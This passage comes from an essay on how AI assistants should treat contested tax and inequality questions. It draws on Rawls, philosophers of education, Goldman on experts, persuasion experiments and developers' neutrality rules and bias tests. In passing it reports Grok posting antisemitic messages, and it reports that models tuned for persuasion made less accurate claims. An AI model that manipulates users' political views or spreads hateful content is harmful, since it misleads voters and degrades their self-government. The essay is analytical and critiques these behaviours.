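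An assistant should use the expert reading, since a finding does not become less certain when a political party rejects it. But it can also draw on the public reading. If a user distrusts the Federal Reserve's figures, repeating that experts accept them probably won't help. The assistant could point out that researchers working from tax returns also find very high concentration, so the user can assess the claim without having to trust the Federal Reserve.

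### Too little left to decide

Rawls's rule might exclude too much even if everyone agreed on what "uncontroversial" meant. In the California case, the strongest claims left would be that billionaires' wealth was enormous, that some owners would respond to the tax, and that it would raise some money at first. Those claims are compatible with revenue of $30 billion or $104 billion, and with the state gaining or losing overall, so a voter limited to them would know very little about the likely results.

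Rawls required political views to be "complete", meaning that their values must give a reasonable answer to nearly every fundamental question. Someone who cares about both liberty and equality, for instance, needs a way to decide between them when they conflict. Rawls also accepted that citizens who use public reason will still disagree. They can then vote, and the result is legitimate law even for those who think it mistaken.

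A complete theory of justice can help people rank values, but it can't supply missing facts. It might imply that a voter should support the tax if the tax would leave poor Californians better off, but the voter would still need to know whether it would. Voting produces a decision without providing that information.

Rawls's essay shows how hard it is to discuss budgets without relying on contested economics. He called several Social Security proposals sensible, including gradually raising the retirement age and raising taxes immediately to avoid larger increases later. Economists can dispute the forecasts behind such proposals, and citizens can disagree about who should bear the cost. Rawls did not violate public reason, because he was writing as a scholar rather than an official, but a senator making the same argument might have had more trouble complying with it.

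Rawls acknowledged that public reason has limits. It mainly addresses conflicts between religions and moral philosophies, but conflicts also arise from differences of class or occupation, and from the "burdens of judgment", his term for the reasons that reasonable people disagree even when they think carefully. He hoped that just institutions would ease the conflicts over class, but expected those from the burdens of judgment to remain. Tax disputes are mostly of these two kinds. A billionaire and a nurse may have the same religion and still disagree about a wealth tax, because the billionaire would pay it and the nurse's hospital would receive the money.

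The objection is simpler to answer for an assistant, because Rawls restricted only the claims people can use to justify a law. An assistant that gives a user the $30 billion and $104 billion estimates and explains why they differ isn't using either to justify a law. If it applied Rawls's restriction to information, it would withhold the estimates a voter most needs to compare.

### An official, a broadcaster and a private adviser

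This argument assumes that public reason applies to assistants, but Rawls's own account suggests that it usually doesn't. He separated the debates of officials and candidates from the "background culture" of churches, universities and other associations. He wrote that public reason does not apply to this culture, "nor to media of any kind". A company's chatbot fits more naturally in the background culture than among judges and legislators.

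If California's tax agency set up an assistant to explain why the state was introducing a tax, the assistant's answers would be official statements, and the agency would owe residents public reasons just as it would in a press release. A candidate who used ChatGPT to write a speech on tax policy would also remain responsible for the reasons in it.

A broadcaster reaches a huge audience but doesn't make laws. British law requires broadcasters to treat political controversies with due impartiality. That duty is closer to neutrality than to public reason, because a broadcaster can interview a bishop who opposes a tax on religious grounds as long as it treats other views fairly. Fisher and colleagues compare assistants with the media, universities and government, where political neutrality can serve the public interest. They also note that private companies' free speech rights count in favor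 of letting them contribute to public discussion.

A private adviser mainly owes honesty and care to the client. An accountant can tell a devout client what their church teaches about wealth, or help them plan with a disputed forecast after explaining that it is disputed. An assistant is most like this adviser in a single conversation, but over a week of conversations with more than a billion users, it has more in common with a broadcaster.

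Whether that reach brings a duty of public reason depends on why one accepts the norm. One argument is that it shows respect for people whom the state coerces. That gives little reason to extend it to an assistant, because users can ignore its answers in a way that taxpayers can't ignore the law. Another argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as less developed, is that citizens who give one another acceptable reasons have a valuable relationship, a kind of civic friendship. On this view, there is more reason to worry about an assistant that millions of people use to form and defend their opinions.

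Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues more broadly in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI systems used in society's main political and economic institutions must meet a standard of public justification. He reasons that Rawls's principles of justice apply to these institutions, which Rawls calls the "basic structure" of society, and that AI increasingly shapes how they work. The argument is strongest for a system that selects tax returns for audit or decides who gets benefits. It is weaker for a chatbot explaining the arguments about a wealth tax, although a chatbot could become part of how a democracy makes decisions if enough voters relied on it.

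In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that developers should use fair processes to choose the principles that govern an AI system's behavior, so that they can justify those principles to people with different values. Public reason seems better suited to these principles than to the assistant's individual answers. A developer could give users of any religion or party an acceptable reason for a rule such as "Explain the strongest arguments on each side of a value dispute." Under that rule, the assistant could still discuss the Gospels, utilitarianism or a disputed economic model when a user asked.

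Even if an assistant could supply impartial principles of justice, it would have to offer users reasons they could assess. Rawls imagined people choosing principles in an "original position", where they don't know their own class, talents or religion. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models reverse this device, because they contain representations of many social identities without living any of them. But it also raises the question of whether a model merely averages the opinions in its training data, reflects the institutions that wrote most of the text, or repeats language that its later training rewarded. Until researchers can tell these possibilities apart, a model's opinion about the justice of a wealth tax gives users little reason to change theirs.

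Assistants could also make good use of what Rawls called conjecture, which means arguing from another person's beliefs to show that person has their own reasons to support a political view. Suppose a user who favors a wealth tax wants to persuade a libertarian friend. The assistant could suggest arguing that some fortunes grew out of government subsidies or legal monopolies, which libertarians tend to oppose. Rawls insisted that people who argue this way be sincere and say openly that they don't hold the premises themselves. The assistant should give the user the same advice, and mention that the argument supports ending the subsidies at least as well as taxing the fortunes.

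## Following the evidence as a norm for assistants

An assistant that follows the evidence judges a claim only by the strength of the evidence, not by whether other citizens could accept the grounds for it, as public reason requires. Following the evidence is hard when a claim has only moderate support, and harder still when it is a value claim.

Philosophers of education have argued about both problems for decades, because teachers also have to decide what to present as true and what to leave open. Pupils and users both rely on a source that often knows more than they do, though the comparison is loose because a user can ignore an assistant more easily than a pupil can ignore a teacher.

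### What the norm requires

*When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) describes the version that the British philosopher Michael Hand defended in 2008. If a claim is known to be true, a teacher should teach it as true. If it isn't known but has enough support to be a live possibility, the teacher should explain it without trying to persuade pupils either way. Hand calls teaching that aims to persuade "directive" and teaching that aims only at understanding "nondirective".

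Hand's version divides claims at a single threshold. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, prefers a scale, with teachers encouraging as much confidence in a claim as the evidence warrants. In the earlier example, a tax has an 80% chance of raising at least $30 billion. Hand's teacher would leave open whether the tax will raise that much, because nobody knows, while Tillson's would say that it probably will. The scale suits assistants better for the reason Jeffrey gives, which is that users have different amounts at stake.

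Tillson would leave a question open only when nobody can say which way the evidence points. Saying the chances are even is different, because "California had a 50% chance of coming out ahead" is a claim about the evidence and needs support.

Following the evidence requires an assistant to assert settled claims without attribution. When the evidence favors a claim less strongly, the assistant should say how strongly. When nobody can tell which way the evidence points, it should set out the considerations. It should hold claims to the same standard whichever side they help.

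An assistant could follow this rule in every sentence and still mislead through its choice of which facts to mention. Tillson therefore adds a second rule, the momentousness criterion, under which schools should cover topics where people could be seriously harmed by being wrong. His example is a smoker who develops lung cancer and asks why no doctor ever mentioned the risk, to which "You never asked" would be a poor answer. Similarly, if a user says they are selling a $2 million family farm to escape the federal estate tax, an assistant should point out that an estate of that size wouldn't owe any, even if the user asked only how to find a buyer.

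Choosing what to mention is not neutral, though. Two economists who disagree about whether billionaires would leave California will also disagree about whether a voter urgently needs to hear about that possibility.

Tone matters too. Tillson notes that teachers can steer a class by nodding at one pupil's remark and raising an eyebrow at another's. An assistant would steer users in much the same way if it answered one side's questions with "Great point" and the other side's with "It's important to be careful here", regardless of the facts that followed.

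### Three tests of what to leave open

Robert Dearden, another philosopher of education, proposed the rule that only evidence and argument can close a question. Hand calls this the epistemic criterion. Under this criterion, a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. Under the behavioral criterion, a question is controversial whenever enough people disagree about it. Under the political criterion, a question is closed only if the shared values of a liberal democracy, such as freedom and equality, settle it.

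The federal estate tax affected only the largest 0.1% of American estates in the early 2010s. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, found that the people they surveyed were "wildly misinformed" about how many estates paid it. Under the behavioral criterion, that disagreement might be enough to make the figure controversial, so an assistant would have to present the mistaken beliefs as another view. The political criterion gives no answer, because nobody can work out a tax statistic from the value of equality, though its defenders would probably say it was meant only for moral questions. Under the epistemic criterion, the assistant should state the figure because tax records establish it.

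The behavioral criterion has the same weakness as the rule that public reason may use only science the public accepts: spreading doubt about a fact would be enough to stop people from treating it as settled. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel tests the three criteria on conspiracy theories and concludes that the behavioral and political ones fail in principle. He considers the epistemic criterion necessary but not sufficient, because conspiracy theories also raise personal and social problems that evidence alone doesn't address.

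Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy object to the epistemic criterion for a different reason. They argue that if a state is about to vote on banning same-sex marriage, a teacher who announces the right answer does not prepare students to take part in that debate. They would sometimes let live political disputes, such as questions on the ballot, determine what a class treats as open.

Tillson replies that critics confuse the aim of a lesson with its method. A teacher can want students to reach a particular conclusion and still let them argue about it. This reply works well for tax facts. An assistant can state how few estates pay the estate tax and also explain why many people dislike it, for example because they think parents should be free to pass on what they earned. A user who heard only the statistic would be poorly prepared to talk to an opponent of the tax.

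### Why a teacher should endorse what the evidence shows

Hand gave two arguments for the epistemic criterion, and both apply differently to assistants. One is that a teacher who won't endorse well-supported claims gives pupils the impression that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief". Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith answer that when a math teacher withholds the solution to a problem, pupils don't think the problem has no solution, because they realize the teacher wants them to work it out.

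Tillson accepts that answer, but it helps assistants much less. A person who asks how many estates pay the estate tax isn't expecting an exercise. If the assistant replies that people have different views, they will reasonably conclude that nobody knows.

Hand also argues that a teacher cannot reliably persuade pupils of a disputed claim by reason alone, because the evidence is not decisive. The teacher must therefore use some kind of pressure, which makes the teaching indoctrination. Tillson thinks this goes too far. A teacher might honestly present grounds good enough to make a belief reasonable, even though denying it would be reasonable too. Early supporters of Darwin's theory could have persuaded people that way. Tillson still thinks teachers shouldn't teach disputed claims as true, but he thinks a better reason is that errors on important questions have serious consequences.

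Hand defended the criterion again in *Revisited* (2026), after almost two decades of objections.

### Whether to assert value claims

Nothing in the epistemic criterion limits it to facts. If evidence and argument can support some value claims better than others, an assistant that follows the norm consistently should apparently assert the best-supported ones too.

In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand argues that teachers should treat justified, controversial and unjustified moral standards differently. They should persuade pupils to accept justified standards, such as keeping promises and not cheating. For controversial standards, such as not eating meat, they should present the arguments on each side. For unjustified standards, they should explain what is wrong with the arguments in favour. Hand writes that presenting every standard as open would be "tantamount to deception".

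Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, justifies the basic moral standards by pointing to the conditions people live in. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so each has some chance of winning a fight. They care less about strangers than about themselves and their families, and there aren't enough resources to satisfy everyone. Together, these conditions make conflict likely and cooperation fragile. Self-interest and sympathy help keep the peace, but not reliably enough. Everyone therefore has reason to want a society in which people feel bound not to kill, steal, lie or cheat, and to treat others fairly, keep promises and help those in need.

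Critics raised the problem of the free-rider, who benefits from other people's honesty while secretly cheating. One billionaire who hides $100 million from the tax authorities won't cause society to collapse. Hand answers that this reasoning only works if most people ignore it, that pretending to be honest all the time is difficult, and that most people care about those they would harm. The second point seems weak for taxes, since an evader can be honest with friends and family and lie on one form a year. Hand's answer therefore has to depend mostly on people's sympathy for those they would harm.

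Even if Hand's argument succeeds, it settles very little about distribution. "Treat others fairly" is on his list, but supporters of flat and progressive taxes both think they are following it. "Help those in need" doesn't settle whether governments should require people to help through taxes. To support progressive taxation in the same way, someone would have to show that cooperation breaks down without it, but it has not broken down in Bulgaria, which has had a flat 10% income tax since 2008.

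An assistant can assert some value claims about taxes as plainly as it would assert a fact. For example, a government should not charge Black citizens a higher income tax rate than white citizens with the same income. Utilitarians, libertarians, egalitarians and most religious believers would condemn such a tax for different reasons, which makes their agreement stronger evidence than if they had all copied one argument.

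Deciding where such cases stop is risky. *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* applies Hand's criterion and concludes that moral objections to homosexual acts are indefensible, so teachers should not treat the question as open, although many people still disagree. A century ago, confident teachers would have called the opposite answer settled. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) agrees with Hand that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating pupils, but warns that in practice they may mistake a controversial standard for an uncontroversial one. A developer whose staff mostly share the same politics could easily make that mistake about taxes.

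The strongest case for asserting more comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. If the arguments for taxing large inheritances are better than the arguments against, an assistant that recognized this but presented the two sides as equal would create a false balance. Tillson also appeals to freedom. He argues that people cannot fully choose their own goals without relevant information, which for him includes good reasons for or against a goal.

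An assistant can answer much of that argument by giving the reasons without the verdict. It can also say that an argument is bad. If a user opposes inheritance taxes only because they tax the same money twice, but supports sales taxes, the assistant can point out that people usually pay sales taxes from income that has already been taxed. The user might then revise either view. The realist can reply that a verdict is useful to someone who can't easily weigh the arguments, but that is true only if the assistant's moral judgment is good and the user has some way to tell that it is.

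Philosophers' disagreement about political values should make anyone less confident of having found the correct answer. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 44% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards egalitarianism, 27% communitarianism and 13% libertarianism. These people had read many of the same arguments. Realists rightly point out that their disagreement doesn't show that no answer is correct.

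Self-government is a separate reason for reticence. Tillson distinguishes knowing what is best from having the right to decide. A doctor may know that a patient should have an operation, but the patient still decides. Citizens similarly have a right to choose their own tax laws, even if an adviser knows more about justice. Stating an opinion doesn't take that right away, and newspapers often endorse ballot measures. But if one assistant gave the same verdict to hundreds of millions of voters, a referendum's result might depend heavily on the judgment of the company that trained it.

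Warnick and Smith suggest a compromise they call soft-directive teaching, in which the teacher states a view, gives reasons and invites pupils to say why it might be wrong. An assistant could do this if a user asked directly for an opinion. Tillson worries that such teaching can slip into sustained advocacy, and an assistant that volunteered its opinion in every conversation about taxes would have the same problem. For most distributive questions, leaving the value judgment open seems better, because the arguments are far from conclusive and the people who know them best still disagree.

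### When a non-expert can trust an expert

Following the evidence is difficult for someone who can't assess it. Few voters could check whether Emmanuel Saez or Joshua Rauh made the better estimate of California's billionaire tax. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a non-expert can still have good reasons to trust one expert over another, and suggests five places to look:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
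- how many other experts agree
- credentials and other experts' assessments
- interests and biases
- track records

The experts' arguments are of limited help to a non-expert, who can't check the technical claims they rely on. But a non-expert can notice when one economist answers every objection while the other keeps ignoring them. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the non-expert is judging the economists' expertise rather than their data. He warns that this is risky, because a skilled debater may seem to know more than they do.

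Counting experts has a less obvious problem. Suppose a user thinks a claim about taxes has a 50% chance of being true, then learns that an economist accepts it. This economist accepts 80% of true claims of this sort and 20% of false ones. The economist is four times as likely to accept the claim if it is true as if it is false, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

How much a second economist's agreement adds depends on this ratio:

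chance that the second agrees with the first, if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees with the first, if the claim is false

If the second economist is equally accurate and independent, the ratio is again 4, and the odds rise to 16:1, a probability of about 94%. If the second always copies the first, they agree whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if the second follows the first only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. If the second agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to about 86%.

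Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group of followers. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. For example, followers might add some evidence if they choose carefully whom to follow. That seems right, but a user still can't rely on simply counting the people on each side, because the user would need to know how the followers chose.

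Interests can be easier to check. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of the studies funded by drug companies. In the California dispute, a user might want to know that Saez advised on the measure's design, although this doesn't show that his estimate was wrong. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to notice, and the evidence on economists' politics suggests this is a real concern.

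Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today couldn't check a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day could. Someone whose predictions keep coming true probably knows something, even if nobody else understands the method. People can check tax forecasts in a similar way, because the government eventually publishes the revenue.

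No future event will show everyone that a wealth tax was just, so neither a philosopher nor an assistant can build a record of being right about fairness that outsiders can check. This is the best reason to treat expertise about values differently from expertise about facts. Moral realists can accept it too, since a moral claim can be true even if nobody can prove that they reliably recognize such truths.

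### Reporting experts or weighing the studies

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing the issue and assessing the experts as ways to respond when experts disagree. Assessing the issue is usually hopeless for someone without training, but an assistant is an unusual novice, if it is one at all, because it can read hundreds of papers, reproduce calculations and compare methods.

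In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested part of this ability using 10,490 findings from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals. Given a study's setting, a cause and a possible effect, models had to predict whether the study found a positive effect, a negative effect, mixed effects or no statistically significant effect. One question described New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase. The best models were right about 84% of the time.

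Across 19 models and all the tasks, average accuracy was 78% when the study found a positive effect, 64% when it found a negative one, and only 19% when it found no significant effect. Models tended to predict that policies have an effect, which is a serious weakness for questions such as the minimum wage, where a small or undetectable effect is one of the main possibilities.

Models also had trouble applying a finding from one place to another. When a related study had found a different kind of effect from the one in question, their average accuracy was 44%, about 11.5 percentage points lower than when they did not see the related study. An assistant that had just read the large Swiss estimate of how owners respond to wealth taxes might make a similar mistake about Sweden. The best model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still got 81% of these cases right, and newer models may do better.

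The test is a limited guide to assistants because it measured whether models could predict published results. Some models may have remembered the papers from training, and an assistant that can read the relevant studies has an easier task than one that must guess what they found. Three economists who tried ten questions per task did better than the commercial models when the related study suggested the wrong answer (47% to 36%), but worse on several other tasks.

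For now, an assistant should usually begin with what experts think, then add its own assessment if it has found something useful. Users can check a report of a survey and know roughly what it means, but they can't easily check an assistant's overall impression of 50 papers. Specific findings are easier to check. If an assistant noticed that *Forbes* had listed Larry Ellison as a Californian years after he left, it should say so even if every published estimate included him, because anyone can verify where he lived.

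Goldman's point about independence applies here too. When an assistant that learned economics from economists' papers agrees with them, its agreement is weaker evidence than a separate experiment would be. Three chatbots that give a user the same answer may have learned it from the same sources. An assistant that departs from expert opinion should therefore say so, explain why, and give the experts' view as well.

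### What facts do to people's opinions

Experiments suggest that facts often change people's beliefs much more than their policy views, though some people hope that giving voters accurate information will end arguments about taxes and others worry that it will amount to propaganda.

In 2011 and 2012, Kuziemko and colleagues recruited about 4,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Half saw interactive information about inequality, which let them find their own place in the income distribution and see what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had been shared equally. They also saw a chart showing that the economy had grown faster in periods with high top tax rates, and learned how few estates paid the estate tax. The other half went straight to the questions.

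| Opinion | Without the information | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10 points |
| Inequality has increased since 1980 | 74% | +12 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | +5 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69% | +3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17% | +36 points |
| Trusts the government | 16% | −3 points |

The information made people noticeably more worried about inequality but had little effect on most of their policy views. Their preferred average tax rate for the richest 1% rose by less than one percentage point, from about 30%. The exception was support for the estate tax, which rose and stayed almost as high a month later. Many people seem to have opposed the tax mainly because they greatly overestimated how many families paid it, and the information corrected that mistake.

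The researchers wanted to find out whether any information could change people's views, so they chose material that they expected to increase support for redistribution. Their results therefore don't show the effect of neutral facts. The growth chart showed only a correlation, and many other things changed between those periods. Under the evidence norm, an assistant could show the chart only with that warning. In a later experiment, a plainer account of the estate tax raised support by about half, while the original account had more than doubled it. The participants were also younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and 20% of those assigned to see the information dropped out, compared with 9% of the others.

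Distrust of government partly explains why some people who are concerned about inequality don't support policies to address it. They can accept the statistics and still doubt that Congress would spend the money well. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked some people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout, which lowered their trust in government without changing how serious they thought inequality was. Those people became less supportive of nearly all the programs against poverty.

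Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2013) compared the Clark Center's panel of economists with a sample of the American public. The two groups' rates of agreement with the same statements differed by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest where the economists agreed most with each other. Telling people what the economists thought made little difference. One reason, according to Kuziemko and colleagues, is that people preferred fuel economy standards to a gasoline tax with a rebate because they didn't trust the government to pay the rebate, while the economists assumed it would. The two groups were in effect evaluating different policies, so an assistant that reports an expert consensus should mention any assumption like this that the user might reject.

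Stefanie Stantcheva (2021) studied how Americans reason about income and estate taxes. Their views on tax policy were more closely related to their beliefs about fairness and government than to their beliefs about how taxes affect the economy. She also showed some participants short videos. A video about who gains and who loses from taxes increased support for progressive taxation, as did one that covered both distribution and economic costs. A video about economic costs alone had little effect. Better estimates of how strongly people respond to taxes might therefore change fewer minds than economists hope.

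Conversations with AI can change people's beliefs and political preferences. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, responding to the evidence each person gave. Average belief fell by about 20%, and the change lasted at least two months. In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of around 10 points.

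Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes political conversations with AI models persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' effect by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue by as much as 27%. Messages full of factual claims worked especially well. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

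That result shows that following the evidence is different from using it to win an argument. A developer who rewarded an assistant for changing users' minds might get one that stated more facts but checked fewer of them. Following the evidence requires only that the facts be right and fairly chosen. If a user learns how few estates pay the estate tax and still wants to abolish it because they think parents should be free to leave everything to their children, the assistant has no error left to correct.

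## The rules set for assistants, and how compliance is tested

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have each published rules that call for accuracy about facts and neutrality about politics. An assistant can easily manage both when explaining how capital gains tax works, but it is harder when a fact helps one side of a dispute. The developers' main political tests measure neutrality much more closely than accuracy, so a high score is little evidence that an assistant gets its facts right.

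### Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains its assistant Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about the values and behavior the company wants. A single paragraph sets out the defaults for political topics. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Claude should be accurate and comprehensive about the facts, make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks, and avoid loaded words. It should generally not volunteer political opinions, and should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

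The word "or" in that phrase creates four cases.

| Agreement on the facts? | Agreement on the values? | Example | What Claude should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | May a government charge Black citizens a higher income tax rate than white citizens? | Say no |
| Yes | No | Is it fair that the richest 1% of Americans own more than the poorest half? | State the shares, then set out the views on fairness |
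| No | Yes | Would a higher minimum wage leave poor workers better off? | Explain the conflicting evidence, without a case for keeping workers poor |
| No | No | Should California have adopted Proposition 40? | Give the range of revenue estimates and the views on fairness |

This reading assumes that Claude looks for consensus on each claim separately. The phrase could instead apply to a whole topic. Wealth taxes are controversial, so Claude would then give several perspectives on everything about them, including how concentrated wealth is. The separate requirement of factual accuracy counts against the second reading, because Claude would be presenting settled facts as one side's opinion.

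The paragraph doesn't specify whose agreement counts as a consensus, which matters for the survey result that most economists think US incomes should be more equal. Elsewhere, Askell and colleagues write that Claude should match its confidence to the evidence even when official scientific bodies take a different position, and should disagree with experts when it has good reason. They also want it to approach moral questions with the rigor and humility it would bring to empirical ones. On this account, Claude should weigh the economists' agreement, but that agreement doesn't settle the question. The paragraph is explicitly meant to make Claude fair to people across the political spectrum, who are more divided than the economists, so Claude should report the economists' view but still treat the value claim as disputed.

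The document also ranks accuracy above balance. Askell and colleagues want honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, while balance is a default that operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can switch off. A debate-practice app could have Claude argue only against wealth taxes, but not deceive users with false figures about who owns what. If a true statement makes an answer look lopsided, the text gives Claude more reason to keep the statement than to restore the balance.

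The honesty rules allow Claude to keep an opinion to itself, so it can decline to say whether a wealth tax is fair. But they forbid giving a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy, which they call "epistemic cowardice". Users may find the two hard to tell apart. If a user asked whether the top 1%'s share of pretax income has risen since 1980, answering only "Economists disagree" would be cowardly. The rules also forbid misleading people through selective emphasis, which would include always mentioning the top 1%'s share of income tax but never their share of income.

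Askell and colleagues admit that their approach to ethics is not fully neutral. Where neutrality isn't possible or desirable, they aim for value judgments that a wide range of people "can feel reasonably comfortable with". This resembles Gabriel and Keeling's recommendation to apply public reason to the principles behind an assistant rather than to each answer.

Anthropic adds shorter instructions in Claude's system prompt, the text a model receives before every conversation. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic uses these to tell Claude to avoid persuasive rhetoric and to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test". A person passes that test by describing an opponent's view so well that its supporters would think the person shared it.

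### OpenAI's Model Spec and xAI's prompts

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The 2025 text told assistants to take an objective point of view by default. They should describe significant views fairly, give each one attention in proportion to its support, and say when a view contradicts well-established evidence. They should not steer users towards an agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts.

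Proportional attention raises the same difficulty as Wikipedia's rule, since expert support matters more for empirical claims and public support for value claims.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". Many questions about taxes contain one or the other. "Why do the rich pay no income tax?", the example discussed earlier, has a false premise. "Why will a wealth tax drive most billionaires out of the country?" has an unsupported one. Nobody has shown that most would leave, but the available studies can't rule it out for every possible tax. An assistant should therefore say that the premise is uncertain, because economists don't know enough to call it false or to explain the departures as if they were certain. It should then discuss what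 owners have done in other countries.

For a few days in July 2025, xAI's published instructions for its assistant, Grok, included a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. The company deleted the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Although the line required substantiation, it encouraged only one kind of unpopular claim. A consistent version would have told Grok to state well-supported claims regardless of who disliked them.

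### The federal purchasing order

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

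In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies' spending, issued a memo on the order that told agencies to put both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Agencies also had to obtain information from sellers, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and users needed a way to report answers that broke the principles. The order and memo apply to government purchases, not to the assistants that companies offer the public. But a company that sells the same model to the government and the public may prefer to train it only once.

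The second principle is mostly about what Patten calls neutrality of aim, because it concerns what developers intentionally build in. A true answer that embarrasses one party doesn't violate it, so the two principles, as written, seldom conflict over settled facts.

The order's requirements of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality can conflict when somebody has to enforce them. Suppose a Treasury employee asks whether the 2017 tax cuts paid for themselves. The evidence is strongly against it, and truth-seeking requires an answer that reflects this. An official who supports the cuts might see that answer as partisan. The seller would then have to show that it came from the evidence and not from the developers' politics, which is difficult because a single answer doesn't show what the developers intended. Answering "Economists disagree" would put the contract at less risk, but it would help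 the employee less. Sellers may also worry more about answers that seem left-wing than right-wing, because the order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which is associated with the left.

Training can bring the principles into conflict too. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, on sets of true and false statements. They then used the reward models to score matched pairs of left-wing and right-wing political statements. Models trained for truthfulness tended to score the left-wing statements higher. The tilt was weak or even reversed on taxes, so it may not matter much for distributive questions. It could also have come from hidden patterns in the training sets, and it doesn't show that the left's values are truer.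 But a developer who noticed such a tilt would have to remove it without making the model less accurate.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests for political bias by making the same request from two opposing viewpoints. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the goal as equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis in both responses. According to AI News, the test has 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, research questions and humor. That total matches one pair for each type of task on each topic.

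A pair on wealth taxes might ask for an essay in favor of taxing billionaires' wealth and an essay against. The model answers each request without seeing the other. A second model, the grader, then reads both answers and judges them in three ways:

- Even-handedness: whether the model helped both sides equally well. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail.
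- Opposing perspectives: whether each answer acknowledges counterarguments. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives "however" and "although" as typical signs.
- Refusals: whether the model did what the user asked or avoided the subject.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 test. It assigned a probability to each verdict, and a cutoff on those probabilities determined which pairs passed. The headline score is the share of pairs that passed for even-handedness.

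| Date | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

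The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The October scores come from an Anthropic post, as reported by The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website. Between those two months, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 called that model slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. If the October test used the full set of pairs, a rise from 94% to 99% would mean failed pairs fell from about 81 to about 14.

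Using Claude to grade Claude raises suspicion of bias, but in 2025 the grader scored Gemini and Grok above both Claude models, so it wasn't simply favoring its own family. The definition of even-handedness is a bigger worry. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, or in which one side got a clearer and better-supported argument. Claude graded these pairs as failures. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, so its 66% score depends heavily on the grader.

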